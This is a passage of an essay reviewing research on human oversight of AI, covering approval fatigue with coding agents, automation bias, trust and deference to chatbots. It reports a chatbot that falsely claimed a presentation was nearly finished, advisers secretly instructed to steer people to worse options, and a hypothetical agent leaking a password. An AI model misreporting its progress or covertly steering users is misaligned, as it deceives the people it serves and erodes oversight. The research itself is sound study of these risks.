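People also catch different problems through permission prompts than through code reviews. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, an exploratory study of developers' practices (2026), points out that an agent's actions can have effects that never appear in the code it produces. Suppose an agent copies a password to an outside server while fixing a bug. A colleague could review the finished code perfectly and find no trace of this. Reviewing code carefully afterward therefore doesn't fully make up for approving commands carelessly.

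By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had also created at least one standing rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Some rules let it run any Python program, which would include a script like the `setup.py` in the earlier example. The share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, but this growth doesn't prove that trust was rising. A rule normally stays in place until somebody removes it, so the share would tend to go up even if users created rules at a constant rate.

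Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use AI agents for software work and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful with requests over time. The true share may be higher, since people may not notice or admit this.

In the survey, 57% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission when they trusted the tool or the company behind it. But 76.6% said they checked requests more carefully when the agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Respondents therefore reported checking selectively, as proponents of the second view recommend.

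Others had given up because of the number of requests. One participant told Salerno and colleagues there was "no way" to go through them all. Another said clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. The researchers warn designers against treating repeated approval as a settled preference, because the user may just be tired or short of time.

### People who became more accurate

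Experience with AI can also make people better at a task. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?*, report six studies in which people rated companies' creditworthiness with advice from an AI system that the researchers had built to be more accurate than the users. Over each study's three sessions, people's first estimates moved closer to the AI's.

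*When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2022) described two experiments of this kind. Business students in South Korea rated 30 companies on a 20-grade scale over about two months. For each company, students recorded their own estimate, saw the AI's rating and chose whether to revise theirs. They could earn extra money for accurate ratings, and learned how well they had done only at the end of each session.

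*The Confidence Equation*, the researchers' own summary for the Journal of Management Studies, reports that people's accuracy rose steadily and that they never deferred to the AI completely. Most people who revised an estimate chose a rating between their own and the AI's. In the 2022 experiments, students accepted the AI's advice in only about a third of their decisions.

These results favour the second view. The students gave their first estimates for each company before seeing the AI's rating, so they weren't just copying it when those estimates moved towards the AI's. They may have learned from earlier advice which features of a company mattered. Students who moved further towards the AI's rating also tended to be more accurate, as expected when the AI is the better judge.

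The students may have improved without learning anything from the AI, though. Rating 30 companies is good practice, and two sets of estimates that both get closer to the right answer will also get closer to each other. Every student in the 2022 experiments received AI advice, so we can't tell how much they would have improved without it. About half of the students used a version of the AI that learned from their own estimates. For those students, the gap could have narrowed because the AI's estimates moved towards theirs.

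The pattern also depended on what other information people saw. In one of the 2022 experiments, students saw each company's rating from the previous year before making an estimate. After adjusting for differences between sessions, Lee and colleagues found that the gap between these students' first estimates and the AI's grew slightly as they rated more companies. The gap shrank among students who didn't see the earlier rating.

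Even if people learn from a good AI system, they may become worse at catching its mistakes. Suppose the AI overrates companies that hold many foreign patents. A student who has learned to rate companies the way the AI does may overrate them too. When its rating matches hers, she will be more confident in a mistake they have both made. She is then less useful as an independent check, even though her ratings have become more accurate on average.

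Average accuracy can hide this kind of loss, as it did with Skitka's students and their automated aid. To find out whether the same thing happened with the credit ratings, researchers would need to measure whether students corrected more or fewer of the AI's badly wrong ratings as they gained experience.

### Separating fatigue from trust

The four bodies of evidence measure different things over different periods, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

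| Evidence | Period | Followed the same people? | Known right answers? | View it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub reviews | Seven months | Yes | No | Can't separate the first view from the second |
| Dangerous-command test | One session | No | Yes | Third |
| Claude Code usage | Mostly five months | No | No | Second and third, weakly |
| Credit ratings | About two months | Yes | Yes | Second |

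None of these studies shows reviewers missing more real mistakes after months of growing trust. The GitHub reviews cover a long enough period, but the researchers don't know which approvals were mistakes. The dangerous-command test has a known right answer, but it covers only one session. The credit-rating studies followed the same people over time and recorded the right answers, but the AI was more accurate than the participants, and their task was to make good estimates rather than to catch the AI's failures.

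Fatigue can also have effects that outlast the session. A programmer tired of approval prompts on a Friday afternoon may create a rule that lets her agent run any Python program. On Monday she is rested, but the rule still suppresses those prompts. Her usage data would show a lasting increase in the agent's freedom, which researchers could easily mistake for growing trust.

An organisation could distinguish fatigue from a longer-term decline in checking by planting errors near the start and end of reviewers' sessions in their first week, and again six months later. If reviewers catch 80% at the start of a session and 50% at the end in both periods, they are tiring during sessions but recovering with rest. If they catch 80% at the start of a session in the first week but only 50% six months later, rest no longer restores their performance, and something about their experience or job has changed.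 The organisation would then need to compare reviewers whose workload had stayed the same, and audit a sample of the system's real output to see whether it had improved enough to justify less checking.

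## Whether trust is what makes people accept wrong answers

People who trust an AI system more tend to accept more of its wrong answers. Trust may cause this deference, as the first view holds. But it may also be that people who never check never find a reason to lose trust, or that a dislike of mental effort makes some people both trusting and careless. Lowering reviewers' trust would make them check more only if trust causes the deference.

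### Puzzles with a secretly unreliable assistant

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. A classic puzzle of this kind asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer is five cents, though ten comes to mind first. Across three experiments, 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at the puzzles. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

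In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot on the same page. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation either way. People with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident in their answers than people who worked alone (77.0% on average, against 65.3%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

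The table shows the share of puzzles people solved in the first experiment and in the third, which added rewards and feedback for some participants.

| | No AI | AI gives right answers | AI gives wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. But the 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot changed people's minds, because many would have fallen for the tempting answer unaided. Suppose people solved 45.8% of the puzzles on which they didn't consult the chatbot, the same share as people without one. Then they solved only about 19% of those on which they consulted it and it gave a wrong answer. If they would also have solved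 45.8% of these alone, the bad advice lowered their success rate by about 27 percentage points. So of every 80 wrong answers they followed, about 27 replaced a right answer, and in the other 53 cases they would have been wrong anyway.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the deadline (72.3%) as without it (74.6%), whereas the third view predicts that rushed people will accept more bad output. Pooling all three experiments gave the third view more support. Under time pressure, the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that people rejected and replaced with the right one fell by about 12 points, to 6.2%. Part of this drop may be due to people running out of time, which counted as a wrong answer.

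Some of the 450 participants in the third experiment could earn 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20.0%. This suggests that without rewards and feedback, people weren't using all their ability to catch its mistakes. But rewards and feedback also helped people solve puzzles without AI, so a wrong answer from the chatbot still left them about 19 points worse off than having no chatbot. Without rewards and feedback, the gap was about 12 points, though chance could explain the difference between the two gaps. The experiment can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the feedback, which may have lowered people's trust by revealing the chatbot's mistakes.

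### Why the link with trust is hard to interpret

In the first experiment, each one-standard-deviation increase in a person's trust score was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. This is a strong link, but Shaw and Nave measured trust instead of assigning it, and people filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles.

It matters whether trust is measured before or after people accept or reject the chatbot's answers. Imagine that 100 people all start with a trust score of 5 out of 7. Twenty of them work through the puzzles themselves, notice that the chatbot is often wrong, reject its mistakes and later rate their trust at 3. The other 80 check nothing and still rate it at 5. The later scores would predict exactly who accepted the wrong answers, even though everyone trusted the chatbot equally when deciding. In this example, checking lowered trust but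 trust had no effect on who checked.

A third factor could also produce the link between trust and accepting wrong answers. People who did better on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, as we would expect if they were better at spotting them. But this score and the other traits Shaw and Nave measured correlated only weakly with trust, so they probably don't explain much of the link.

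In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) observed checking more directly. They gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly, and used a browser extension to record which other pages people opened. Checking was largely a personal habit, with 82 people consulting ordinary websites for every question and 63 never doing so. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, but this study also measured trust after the task.

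Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned how friendly the chatbot was. People agreed with more wrong answers from the friendly version, which used emojis and enthusiastic language, but its friendliness had no detectable effect on whether they checked the answers. The increase in agreement was only modestly significant. If it holds up, a chatbot's manner can make people accept more errors without making them check less. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) also varied a chatbot's warmth. People who thought the AI was more competent relied on it more, but the study found no evidence that the chatbot's style affected reliance by changing trust.

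Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found almost no link between how much they trusted chatbots' answers and whether they double-checked information before acting on it. The correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and −1 would mean that checking falls in exact proportion as trust rises. But Pyae measured trust and checking with one question each and relied on participants' own reports of checking. Five participants also gave the same response to every question, and a person who ticks "agree" throughout appears both trusting and careful. Without these five, the correlation was −0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.04. The survey is therefore evidence against a strong link but not against a modest one.

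### Giving up on "I don't know"

A reviewer who isn't sure whether an output is right can say so and pass it to someone else. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people are less likely to admit uncertainty when AI offers an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers gave some participants, selected at random, access to advice from an AI model, and chose questions that this model nearly always got wrong.

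In the last three experiments, some people earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". The table shows how often people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 (reminders about the money) | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
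| 4 (AI advice shown automatically) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Across the experiments, people without a financial incentive got 27.5% of the questions right on their own but only 9.2% with AI. Since they attempted more questions with AI, they must have got some questions wrong that they would have got right on their own. In experiment 2, their average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

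In experiment 2, money had no detectable effect on how often people answered "I don't know". In experiments 3 and 4, it raised that rate by about 6 points among people with AI, reversing part of the drop seen with AI. Money also made people with AI more accurate in all three experiments. In experiment 3, for example, they sought the AI's advice less often when money was involved and got 16% of the questions right instead of 11%.

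Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to suspend judgement, not their ability. Ten cents can't teach anyone what colour a uniform was or how to recognise a doubtful answer, so if people with the same AI do better as soon as money is at stake, they must already have been able to. This suggests that at least some deference resembles the inattention in the flight-simulator experiments rather than the loss of skill that Bainbridge feared.

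The argument doesn't explain the whole effect, because even with money at stake in experiment 3, access to AI cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 41% to 8%. Larger rewards might have closed more of that gap, in which case it too was a matter of willingness. But a fluent answer might also distort people's sense of how much they know, and paying them wouldn't necessarily correct that.

Misplaced trust could explain these results too. If a person thinks her answer has a chance *p* of being right, she can expect to gain

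10 × *p* − 10 × (1 − *p*) = 20 × *p* − 10 cents

by giving it. This is more than she gets for "I don't know" whenever *p* is above 50%. Someone who believes that the AI is right 80% of the time expects to make 6 cents by copying its answer, so she has no financial reason to decline.

The researchers argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants had little way of knowing that somebody had picked questions the AI would fail. More advanced chatbots often got most of these questions right, so people used to such chatbots could have had good reason to expect a correct answer. Marcoccia and colleagues say they haven't tested whether people accept wrong answers because they trust the AI, because committing to an answer that is already available seems easier, or because fluent wording suppresses doubt.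 Asking participants beforehand how often they expected the AI to be right would have helped to show whether trust was the cause.

### Relying on AI without trusting it

Some people rely on a system they have a low opinion of, as Skitka's students did with their automated aid. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants, describes a similar case among doctors. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021), radiologists rated advice on chest X-rays lower in quality when it came from AI, but relied on it anyway.

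Romeo and Conti conclude that trust alone doesn't explain automation bias. The studies they reviewed also point to workload, time pressure and how hard it is to verify an answer. Another cause is anchoring, in which people's judgements shift towards the first answer they see. A radiologist who sees the AI's diagnosis before examining the scan may look for signs that confirm it, whether or not she trusts the AI.

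The same review, however, calls trust "a central determinant of overreliance". It cites a study by Küper and colleagues (2025) of 223 dermatologists, in which trust accounted for up to 24.1% of the variation in how much they relied on AI. That is a lot for a single attitude, but it leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained. The figure also includes reliance on correct advice, and it is a correlation, so it doesn't show that trust caused the reliance. Romeo and Conti don't combine the 35 studies into one estimate, so their review doesn't show how much trust matters compared with workload or anchoring.

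Convenience can also lead people to rely on AI more than on sources they trust more. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they trusted their instructors and teaching assistants more than AI but relied on AI more, because it was easy to reach and they could ask it questions anonymously, without the social discomfort of asking a person. This explains why students ask AI first, but it doesn't show whether they check its answers.

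### Weighing gains against errors

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, propose that trust is the wrong focus. Their Google-funded study followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through video diaries and interviews. Many felt that AI had increased their agency, meaning their ability to shape their own lives. According to Beacock and colleagues, these users were weighing that gain against the likely consequences of an error more than they were deciding whether to trust a chatbot.

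A business owner in the study asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot because she felt it had improved her life in other ways. A medical student was discussing investments with a chatbot when it invented a key figure, and he didn't notice until much later. He told the researchers, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

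The student's case is more relevant to oversight because he missed a mistake by a system he said he didn't trust. But he described his attitude after discovering the error, and may have trusted the chatbot more at the time. The business owner knew that her AI had failed, so her story explains why people keep using unreliable AI, not why they accept answers they don't know are wrong. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish causes, and they chose people who already used AI heavily.

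Their account also leaves more room for trust than they suggest. Suppose a person gains *G* when an AI system does a task correctly and loses *L* when it makes a mistake. If she thinks it has a chance *p* of being correct, using it is worthwhile when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or *p* > *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If trust is the belief that a system will do the task well, then *p* measures her trust. Weighing gains against errors therefore requires some trust, but sometimes very little. If a correct answer saves her $100 and a wrong one costs her $20, she should use the system as long as she thinks it is right more than one time in six. If a wrong answer costs her $900, she needs to think it is right more than 90% of the time.

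This may help explain why studies disagree about trust. If people's estimates of *p* ranged from 50% to 95%, they would all use the system for the first task, so researchers would find no link between trust and reliance. For the second task, small differences in trust would determine who used it. A single survey question about chatbots in general mixes both kinds of task.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

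To show that trust causes deference, researchers have to change people's trust and see whether their checking changes too. Romeo and Conti describe three experiments that come close:

- Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists positive or negative information about AI before they read mammograms with its help. It made no significant difference to their diagnoses.
- Kupfer and colleagues (2023) warned some people choosing between job candidates that their AI system could make mistakes. Those people checked its recommendations more thoroughly.
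- Nourani and colleagues (2022) varied whether people saw a system's strengths or its weaknesses first. Those who saw its strengths first relied on it more and made more errors.

The second and third results suggest that trust is a cause, but each has another explanation. A warning can remind people to check without changing what they think of the system, and seeing the system's weaknesses first may teach them what its mistakes look like. The radiologists' result is evidence against trust as a cause only if the information changed how much they trusted the AI, and the review doesn't report whether it did.

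A better experiment would randomly divide reviewers into two groups that use the same AI system, with the same planted errors, number of cases, time limit and pay. Beforehand, one group would see real examples of the system succeeding, and the other would see real examples of it failing. The examples should come from a different kind of task, so that neither group learns where to look for errors. Reviewers would rate their trust before the first case. The researchers would record whether reviewers opened the evidence behind each output, how long they spent on it and how many planted errors they caught.

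If the more trusting group checked less and missed more errors, trust would be a cause of accepting wrong answers. If the groups differed in trust but checked equally well, trust would be correlated with deference in the studies that found a link, but would not cause it. If the groups didn't differ in trust, the examples would have failed to change it, and the experiment couldn't show whether trust has an effect.

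Researchers could also test the third view by giving half of each group twice as many cases in the same time. Suppose greater trust cut the share of errors caught from 60% to 50%, while doubling the workload cut it from 60% to 30%. The first view would then be right that trust weakens oversight, but an organisation would catch more errors by reducing the workload than by reducing trust.

If each reviewer saw one planted error, the experiment would need nearly 400 people in each group to detect, with reasonable confidence, a fall from 60% to 50% in the share who caught it. Planting more errors per person would reduce that number, but reviewers who caught several would start to trust the system less, and the difference between the groups would shrink.

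## Whether people defer to AI as they defer to authority

A nurse may give a patient a drug because she agrees that he needs it, or because a doctor has ordered it. If reviewers treat AI systems as some nurses treat doctors, they may approve an output because it came from an AI, regardless of what they think of it. Experiments on trust can't easily rule this out when all the participants know that the answers come from an AI.

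People obey a command because the person giving it is entitled to do so, but they accept advice because they come to think the adviser is right. A soldier may carry out an order while still thinking it foolish. A patient who thinks her doctor's advice is foolish can ignore it, and if she follows it, she has usually changed her mind.

Approving an AI system's output looks more like accepting advice than obeying an order. A coding agent can't order a programmer to run `python3 setup.py`. It has to ask for her approval, so she has the formal authority even if the agent's proposal decides the matter in practice. A reviewer comes closest to obedience when she believes an output is wrong and approves it anyway, but even then she may be obeying a person. The Polish employment advisers, for example, were following managers who had banned changes to the algorithm's categories.

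### Milgram's shocks and Hofling's telephone calls

The psychologist Stanley Milgram described the best-known experiment on obedience in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). Forty men aged 20 to 50 came to Yale University believing they would help study how punishment affects learning. An experimenter told each of them to give a man in the next room an electric shock whenever he got a word pair wrong, moving up one switch each time through a row of 30, from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the man was an accomplice. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

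In Milgram's experiment, none of the 40 men stopped before 300 volts, and 26 (65%) continued to 450. Yale students Milgram had asked for predictions expected about 1% to do so. Many participants sweated, trembled and protested as they continued, so they hadn't simply been persuaded that the experimenter was right.

In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues tested nurses' deference to doctors in working hospitals. A stranger calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses, each alone on her ward, and told them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. He said he would sign the order when he arrived. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, and hospital rules didn't allow nurses to act on telephone orders. Twenty-one of the 22 set off to give the drug before an observer stopped them. The capsules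 contained only sugar. When the researchers described the same situation to 12 other nurses, ten said they would refuse.

About half of the 21 said afterwards that they had noticed the dose was too high. Those who noticed obeyed in something like Milgram's sense, because they knew of a reason to refuse and went ahead anyway. The others hadn't taken in the label, so they were more like a programmer who approves a script without opening it.

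In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a test with Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and let them talk to colleagues first. Only two of 18 nurses were prepared to give the overdose. The doctor's rank was no lower than in Hofling's experiment, so rank alone can't explain why nearly all of Hofling's nurses complied. A programmer who is alone with an agent, reviewing code in a language she barely knows, is more like Hofling's nurses than Rank and Jacobson's.

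### Following without orders

In *Contesting the "Nature" of Conformity* (2012), the psychologists Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that people follow an authority when they identify with its goal, which they call engaged followership. On their reading, Milgram's participants kept going despite their distress because they believed they were contributing to science at a respected university. Many people have instead taken Milgram's result to mean that people obey authority more or less automatically.

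They point to the experimenter's phrases. "The experiment requires that you continue" appeals to the science, while "You have no other choice" is a plain order. When Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's experiment in 2009, nobody who heard the plain order carried on. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because those people had already resisted the other three phrases and so were the most reluctant. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney avoided this problem in 2014 by giving each participant only one of the phrases, in an online task that became steadily more unpleasant. The appeal to science kept people going for longer than the order did.

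Milgram's work on obedience may be relevant to AI agents even though they don't give orders, because engaged followership requires only a shared goal. A user has an obvious reason to think she shares her agent's goal, since she set it.

People seem slow to notice when an AI has given them bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues, in which 233 people rated four options for an everyday decision before and after consulting an AI adviser. The decisions included choosing a fitness tracker and dealing with criticism at work, and the researchers had designed one option to be the best. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option, which raised the odds that people preferred one roughly five- to eightfold. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called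 these advisers helpful, depending on the adviser and the kind of decision. For the neutral adviser, the figure was 97.5% in financial decisions and 87.2% in emotional ones.

That fits engaged followership, but it fits ordinary persuasion just as well. The advisers changed people's minds, which didn't require anyone to identify with anything.

Other features of the obedience experiments don't carry over to AI. Milgram's participants had strong evidence that they were hurting someone, whereas a reviewer who approves a bad output usually doesn't know it is bad. Milgram's experimenter accepted responsibility for what happened when participants asked, while an organisation may hold a reviewer responsible for a system she barely controls. The experimenter also stood in the room, and when he gave his instructions by telephone instead, only about a fifth of participants continued to the highest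 shock. But Hofling's caller also used the telephone, so people can defer to a distant authority when they have no particular reason to resist.

### Robots in a fire and in a simulated war

Experiments with robots come closer to testing a machine's authority. In Paul Robinette and colleagues' *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), a robot guided 26 participants to a meeting room, making obvious mistakes on the way with half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot pointed towards a back exit that participants hadn't used, though they could have left through the door they had come in by. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had just seen it make mistakes.

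In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still didn't leave the way they had come in.

These results look like obedience, but the participants may have been obeying the researchers rather than the robot. They were in a university building, and the researchers had introduced the robot as their guide. They may have assumed that the university wouldn't send them into a fire, or guessed that the fire wasn't real and that they were meant to follow the robot. No group saw a cardboard arrow instead of the robot, so we can't tell whether the robot's status made any difference.

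UC Merced's *Study* (2024) reports two experiments by Colin Holbrook and colleagues on simulated drone strikes. Participants saw eight photographs of targets, each for less than a second, with a symbol marking the target as an ally or an enemy. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it showed an ally or an enemy and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people changed their minds about two-thirds of the time. Accuracy fell from about 70% for first choices to about 50% for final choices.

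The participants were motivated to take the task seriously. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and had urged them to treat the simulation as real. They had also told participants that the robot had limited abilities and could be wrong.

But participants didn't know that the advice was random. If two witnesses remember a photograph differently, the sensible thing is to believe whichever has the better memory. Suppose a participant is right 70% of the time and thinks the robot is right 80% of the time. When they disagree, the chance that she is right is

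(0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 37%

so she should switch. If she thinks the robot is right only 60% of the time, her own chance is about 61% and she should keep her answer. Changing her mind could therefore come from an inflated belief about the robot's accuracy, which is misplaced trust, without any deference to its status.

The robot's appearance made little difference. A full-size android that gestured at the screen was only marginally more persuasive than box-like robots that looked nothing like people. We would expect a bigger gap if participants were responding to something like a commanding officer. But the robot had the last word, and it never changed its assessment, while participants had two chances to change theirs. This may have pressured people who were unsure.

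The robots in both experiments are now old, and neither did any work for its user. An AI agent in 2026 writes code, runs it and argues for its choices, so people have more reasons to defer to it than to a robot that pointed at a door.

### An agent with a hidden preference

In Anthropic's study *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 practitioners of causal inference (statistical methods for working out what caused what) a realistic task to do with Claude Code. They had to estimate an advisory programme's effect on farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to extend or end the programme. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), they worked with Claude Opus 4.8 for about an hour.

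Before making a final recommendation, analysts in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) had to choose between crop yield per hectare and yield per dollar of operating costs, between two methods of comparison, between all member farms and only those enrolled in the programme, and between weighting farms equally and weighting them by production. A competent analyst could defend either option in each case. For every participant and every decision, including the final recommendation, a coin flip secretly set which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly went against it.

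On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers also measured the effect by how much more often people chose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

| Effect of the agent's preference on | Percentage points | Could chance explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| The four analytical decisions | +72 | Very unlikely (p < 0.001) |
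| Abandoning a side already taken | +53 | Very unlikely (p < 0.001) |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 | Quite possibly (p = 0.110) |
| The final recommendation | +17 | Possibly (p = 0.069) |

The 86% and the 72 points are the same result. If 86% choose an option when the agent favours it and 14% choose it when the agent favours the other option, the difference is 72 points. By the same arithmetic, 17 points on the final recommendation means about 58% of people went along with the agent, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

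So the analysts seem to have kept the big decision for themselves, but much of it was already settled by then. The agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Suppose the programme got farmers to buy more fertiliser. Yield per hectare might rise while yield per dollar fell, and an analyst who had accepted the agent's choice of measure would then reach the matching recommendation honestly and on her own. (Herdağdelen and colleagues describe the 82% as an exploratory result, so it needs repeating. KIberblick also notes that they registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.)

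The third row of the table is closest to Milgram's experiments, because an analyst who recommends a policy that her own estimate counts against is acting against her own evidence, as Milgram's participants did. The experiment had 50 participants, too few to show whether the agent's preference made this more common. It does clearly show people adopting the agent's view on questions where they had no firm answer.

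The participants' later explanations also don't suggest obedience, since people who have followed an order can usually say so. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers, though 77% repeated its arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They recalled most of their decisions accurately. Their failure to mention the agent is less surprising given that the researchers had asked them to justify their choices, and "the agent suggested it" is a poor justification for an expert to give. Even so, an organisation can't find out how far an agent shaped an analysis by reading the analyst's reasons.

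Experts can overlook the influence of information that has no authority. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the asking prices on property listings. The prices swayed experienced estate agents as much as they swayed undergraduates, but the students admitted it and the agents largely denied it. Sellers have an obvious interest in a high asking price, so the agents were anchoring on it without deferring to anyone's expertise.

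Anthropic's experiment doesn't show which of these influences was at work. The agent was a capable AI system that offered the first option and gave reasons for it. It was also doing the work, so going along with it was easier than redirecting it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants "were persuaded or went along". No group received the same arguments from a human colleague or an anonymous note.

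Following the agent also didn't lead to mistakes, because both options were defensible. An analyst who doesn't much mind which measure she uses loses nothing by taking the agent's suggestion, which fits the view that checking less can be sensible. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, calls the task fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them. She adds that small influences could still move a whole system in one direction. If thousands of analysts use the same agent, their studies may agree because the agent tends to suggest one option, and readers could mistake that agreement for independent confirmation. The organisational economist Nicolai Foss also discussed the experiment in a November 2026 essay on keeping a human in the loop.

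### The same recommendation, with and without reasons

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested what an explanation adds to an AI's recommendation. They used 48 real applications to a 2024 competition for projects that make healthcare more equal. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, decided which applications should go through to the next round. They judged some alone. For others, they saw a recommendation from GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, with or without a written explanation.

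Evaluators who saw an AI recommendation, with or without an explanation, were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a project than those working alone. The explanation made no significant difference when the AI's reason for rejection was a matter of fact. When the reason was a matter of judgement, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often if they saw an explanation, and this was true for experts and non-experts alike.

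*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that, in a newer version of the research, recommendations without explanations improved evaluators' decisions. Explanations made evaluators follow the AI more without improving their decisions, because they also followed it when it wrongly rejected a project. The researchers counted a rejection as wrong if an independent panel of experts would have let the project through. That standard is reasonable for a competition, but it is less objective than a biopsy result.

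These evaluators dealt with the same AI in both cases, so the fact that it was an AI can't explain the difference. The reasons themselves persuaded people, and Wright quotes the researchers' view that persuasive text took the place of "independent verification". A well-written explanation might also make the AI seem cleverer, in which case some of the effect would come from evaluators' higher opinion of it.

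Explanations may help when a reviewer can test them. Using records of mouse movements and clicks, Lane and colleagues found that evaluators who engaged more with factual grounds for rejection were more likely to overrule the AI, especially when it had explained itself. A claim that an application lacks a budget sends the evaluator to the budget page. If the AI calls the idea unoriginal, there is no page to look at. (People who already doubt a recommendation probably click more too, so the clicking may not have caused the overruling.)

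### The same grade from a colleague and from an AI

The opposite design keeps the content the same and changes only the named source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a piece of student work with a grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a human colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI system had. The grade was always wrong. A checklist marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could easily see that the work deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other.

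The table shows the average distance between the teachers' own grades and the fair grade. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away.

| | Supposedly from a colleague | Supposedly from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. The two groups' corrections differed by 0.2 points before adjustment and by 0.3 points after Goulas and colleagues adjusted for differences between teachers. Their headline figure of 22% is based on the adjusted gap. When the grade was too lenient, whether teachers thought it came from an AI made no detectable difference.

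News coverage has made the second result sound better than it was. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, writes that teachers returned the inflated AI grade to its fair level, and the paper itself uses a similar phrase. But teachers who saw a lenient grade gave final grades almost 2 points away from the fair one, further off than those who saw a harsh grade. They corrected lenient errors equally badly regardless of who had supposedly made them.

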